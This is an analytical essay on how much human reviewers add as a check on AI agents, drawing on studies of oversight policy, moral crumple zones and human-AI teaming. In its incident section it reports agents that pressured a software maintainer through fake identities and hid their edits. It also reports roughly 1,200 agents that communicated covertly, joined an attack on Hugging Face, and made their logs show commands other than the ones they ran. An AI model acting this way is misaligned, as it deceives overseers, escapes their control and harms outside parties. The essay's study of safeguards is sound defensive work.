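Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 such policies and found two flaws. First, people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. As a result, the policies also give a false sense of security. An agency can adopt a faulty or controversial algorithm without fixing it by pointing to a human overseer, and the agency and its supplier can blame that overseer when something goes wrong.

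Green would make the institution responsible instead. Before an agency could use an algorithm, it would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that any human oversight it planned would work. The public could then review and reject the proposal. A company could apply part of this to its own agents by measuring how often its reviewers catch problems before counting them as a safeguard.

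Green's argument concerns government algorithms, many of which advise officials on individual cases. Agents that act by themselves raise different problems. The argument also doesn't imply that a bad system would be safer without its overseer. It is strongest where an organisation deploys a system that it would have rejected without the promise of human review.

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that the human operator nearest to a highly automated system can absorb the blame and so protect the technology's reputation, even if the operator had little control over what happened. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

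One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct reading of the water level, so operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the uranium core melted. Newspapers blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but points out that managers had known about a clogged pipe for weeks and had encouraged staff to cut corners when testing valves.

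Elish also discusses the Tempe crash, which supports her argument less clearly. The operator deserved some of the blame because she wasn't watching the road, although Uber's decisions also contributed to the crash.

A reviewer who approved the deletion of the old orders would be easy to blame. The log would show their name beside the command, but not that the request had left out the nightly job. Outcome bias would make the approval look worse once the finance report failed.

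### When people overrule a better system

Adding a person can make decisions worse, even if nobody misplaces the blame. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people alone, the AI alone, and the two together performed.

People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations. But the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The result depended heavily on the task and on who was better to begin with:

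| Experiments | Combination compared with the better of the two alone |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Choosing between set options | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as text or an image | +0.19 (could be due to chance) |
| The person was better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The AI was better than the person | −0.54 |

In one of the experiments, people spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached only 69%. When the task was classifying birds, people were right 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust the AI, while people who are bad at it overrule the AI in the wrong cases.

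In over 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer, much as a reviewer does. Giving people an explanation or the AI's confidence level made no significant difference on average, which suggests that adding explanations to approval prompts may not fix them. But most of the tasks involved a single judgement, and the scores were usually averages. A reviewer who is there mainly to prevent a rare disaster could be worth having even if they lower the average score.

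The experiments also predate today's agents. In Anthropic's later test, from 2026, an automated classifier caught far more planted commands than people did. If the pattern Vaccaro and colleagues found applies here, letting those people overrule the classifier would have made the results worse, though Anthropic didn't test this.

### What a person can add

The bird result is also a reason to keep people involved when they know something the AI doesn't. As Green describes it, the usual case for human discretion is that a person can respond to circumstances an algorithm ignores. Someone from finance could do this with the old orders.

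People also have to decide what a consequence is worth. Suppose an automated reviewer correctly predicts that deleting the orders will save $400 a month and make comparisons with earlier years impossible. That forecast helps the company's managers, but they still have to decide whether the savings are worth losing the comparisons, which depends on what they want from their records.

A third reason is that someone must be answerable. A customer who loses data needs a person who can explain the decision and remedy the loss. This doesn't conflict with Elish's argument as long as people are held responsible for what they control. The manager who gave the agent permission to delete live data should answer for that choice, and the reviewer should answer only for what they could reasonably have known.

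A rough test using Anthropic's figures suggests that people tend to miss the same dangerous commands as an automated classifier, which makes them less useful as a check on it. The classifier allowed 116 of the dangerous commands, and testers refused six of those (5%), compared with 15% of the commands it blocked. If the two had made mistakes independently, testers would have refused about 16 of the 116, and chance alone would rarely produce so large a shortfall.

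The testers weren't working on their own projects, so that test gave them little chance to use what they knew. When spotting a harm depends on local knowledge, as with the failed finance report, the right employee might catch many cases that an automated reviewer misses. To find out, we would need to test employees on systems they know.

### One malicious change and 70,000 messages

Two incidents from July 2026 show how much the reviewer's situation matters. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced AI models, describes the first in its *Incident Report* (2026). The report covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise in which agents had access to the open internet and some of the models' usual safety filters were off. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's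 GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities, and used them to pressure one maintainer to approve the change. When someone challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

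The maintainer had several advantages over most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment. The maintainer was judging one proposed change to a familiar project and could read the code, and the change couldn't enter the project without approval. The change also came from a stranger, which gives people more reason for suspicion than a request from their own agent. The decision probably depended mainly on recognising bad code or suspicious behaviour, and partly on predicting what the code would do.

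One success isn't enough to estimate how often reviewers catch malicious code, and a maintainer who approved some might never find out. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. Its staff, who weren't approving the agents' actions, discovered the activity on 28 July, three days after it began, because general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic.

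The second incident was far too large for anyone to review in this way. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined agents that OpenAI was running on a cybersecurity test. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

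On average, that is one message or file every six seconds, day and night, for five days. A reviewer who spent ten seconds on each would need 194 hours, or nearly five working weeks. Even afterwards, METR's three investigators had to leave much of the analysis to what they called "often-unreliable AI agents".

The agents left messages by creating folders in a store of software packages, using only the permissions they needed to install software. A reviewer asked to approve one of these actions alone might easily have taken it for routine. Some agents also found a way to make their records show a different command from the one they had run, so even a careful reviewer of those records would have judged the wrong command. METR found this in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale.

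No one was assigned to approve the 70,000 messages, so the incident isn't evidence that reviewers failed. A person could still have helped by setting limits beforehand, such as giving each agent a separate package store, or by stopping every run at the first sign of contact between agents.

### How much a second check adds

Many systems will have an automated reviewer as well as a human one. Suppose a company's agents propose 10,000 actions, ten of them harmful. At the rounded catch rates from Anthropic's experiment, a person would catch 14% of harmful actions and an automated reviewer would catch 89%.

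The person alone lets through 10 × 0.86 = 8.6 harmful actions, and the automated reviewer alone lets through 10 × 0.11 = 1.1. If the person instead checks everything the automated reviewer allows, and their mistakes are independent, 10 × 0.11 × 0.86 = 0.95 harmful actions go ahead. The person therefore stops about 0.15 harmful actions, or one for every 65,000 actions the agents propose.

If the person's mistakes overlap with the automated reviewer's as they did in Anthropic's experiment, the person catches only about 5% of what the automated reviewer misses. That stops 1.1 × 0.05 = 0.055 harmful actions, or one for every 180,000. If the person misses everything that the automated reviewer misses, the second check stops no additional harmful actions.

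| Arrangement | Harmful actions that go ahead, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Person alone | 8.6 |
| Automated reviewer alone | 1.1 |
| Both, with independent mistakes | 0.95 |
| Both, with overlapping mistakes | 1.05 |
| Automated reviewer, with a person able to release what it blocks | 8.8 |

The last row assumes that the automated reviewer also blocks 1% of the harmless actions, about 100 of them, and that the company asks a person to check everything blocked and release the false alarms. The person sees about 109 actions, of which 8.9 are harmful. If they still catch only 14% of the harmful ones, they release 7.7. With the 1.1 that the automated reviewer missed, 8.8 harmful actions go ahead, slightly more than if the company had no automated reviewer.

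People would probably do better than 14% here, because they would know that the system had flagged each action and that about one in 12 would be harmful. But they would have to refuse nine out of ten of the harmful actions to keep the total below two. A company should therefore test how well reviewers judge blocked actions before letting them release any.

People raise false alarms too. If the person checking the allowed actions refuses 3% of the harmless ones, they refuse about 300 harmless actions while stopping an average of 0.15 harmful ones, or roughly 2,000 for each harmful action stopped. Some of those refusals may be useful for other reasons, such as when the user has changed their mind. The rest delay work and give people a reason to switch the prompts off.

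Making actions reversible can prevent more permanent harm than adding a human reviewer. If the company can undo 80% of the harmful actions before they cause lasting damage, the automated reviewer alone leaves 1.1 × 0.2 = 0.22 permanent harms. Adding a person, with no way to undo actions, leaves at least 0.95. The 80% is an assumption, and it would be much lower if nobody noticed the harms in time.

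### When a reviewer adds protection

A company can estimate whether a human check is worthwhile by comparing what it prevents with what it costs. The check pays for itself if

h × c × L > cost of review

where h is the number of harmful actions that reach the reviewer, c is the share of them that the reviewer refuses, and L is the loss from each one that goes ahead.

If the person reviews all 10,000 actions after the automated reviewer, at ten seconds each, the work takes about 28 hours. If an hour costs $50 and each harmless refusal costs $5, the review costs about $2,900 in total. With h = 1.1 and c = 0.05, the review is worth that cost only if a harmful action would cost more than about $53,000.

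Now suppose only 50 of the 10,000 actions are irreversible, including two of the ten harmful ones. The company sends only those 50 to the human reviewer, who spends ten minutes on each. The review takes just over eight hours and costs about $420. On average, the automated reviewer misses 0.22 of the two harmful actions. If the extra time raises the human reviewer's catch rate to 50%, the check is worth its cost when a harmful action would cost more than about $3,900. Even if the catch rate stays at 5%, the threshold is lower than before, at about $39,000.

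Fewer decisions therefore reduce the work of review, but the larger gain comes only if the reviewer catches more. More time won't help if the reviewer can't see the consequences. A reviewer could spend ten minutes studying the command to delete the old orders and learn nothing about the nightly job. As with the spa booking, the decisive fact is on another screen, so the prompt has to show what depends on the table, or the company has to send the command to someone who already knows.

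The reviewer also needs this time before the action takes effect, and has to be free to use it. An alert 0.2 seconds before a crash comes too late to be useful, and an official allowance of ten minutes won't help a reviewer whose manager counts the prompts they clear each hour.

Reviewers need the authority to change requests as well as refuse them. The maintainer in AISI's report could keep the code out despite pressure from several apparent users, and a company's reviewer needs the same protection from colleagues who want the job finished. A reviewer who can only approve or refuse may approve a plan they have doubts about because refusing would stop useful work.

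Even with all of this, a reviewer will miss some harms, so the company also needs a way to undo what the reviewer approves. Moving the old orders to cheap storage would make that possible. Some actions, such as emailing every customer, can't be made reversible. For these, the company has to rely more on the other conditions, and it can reasonably refuse the action if it can't meet them.

When agents act too quickly or too often for any of this, people can still make the important decisions in advance. An engineer can decide once that no agent may permanently delete rows from a live table. That rule would protect the old orders even if the engineer had never heard of the nightly job.
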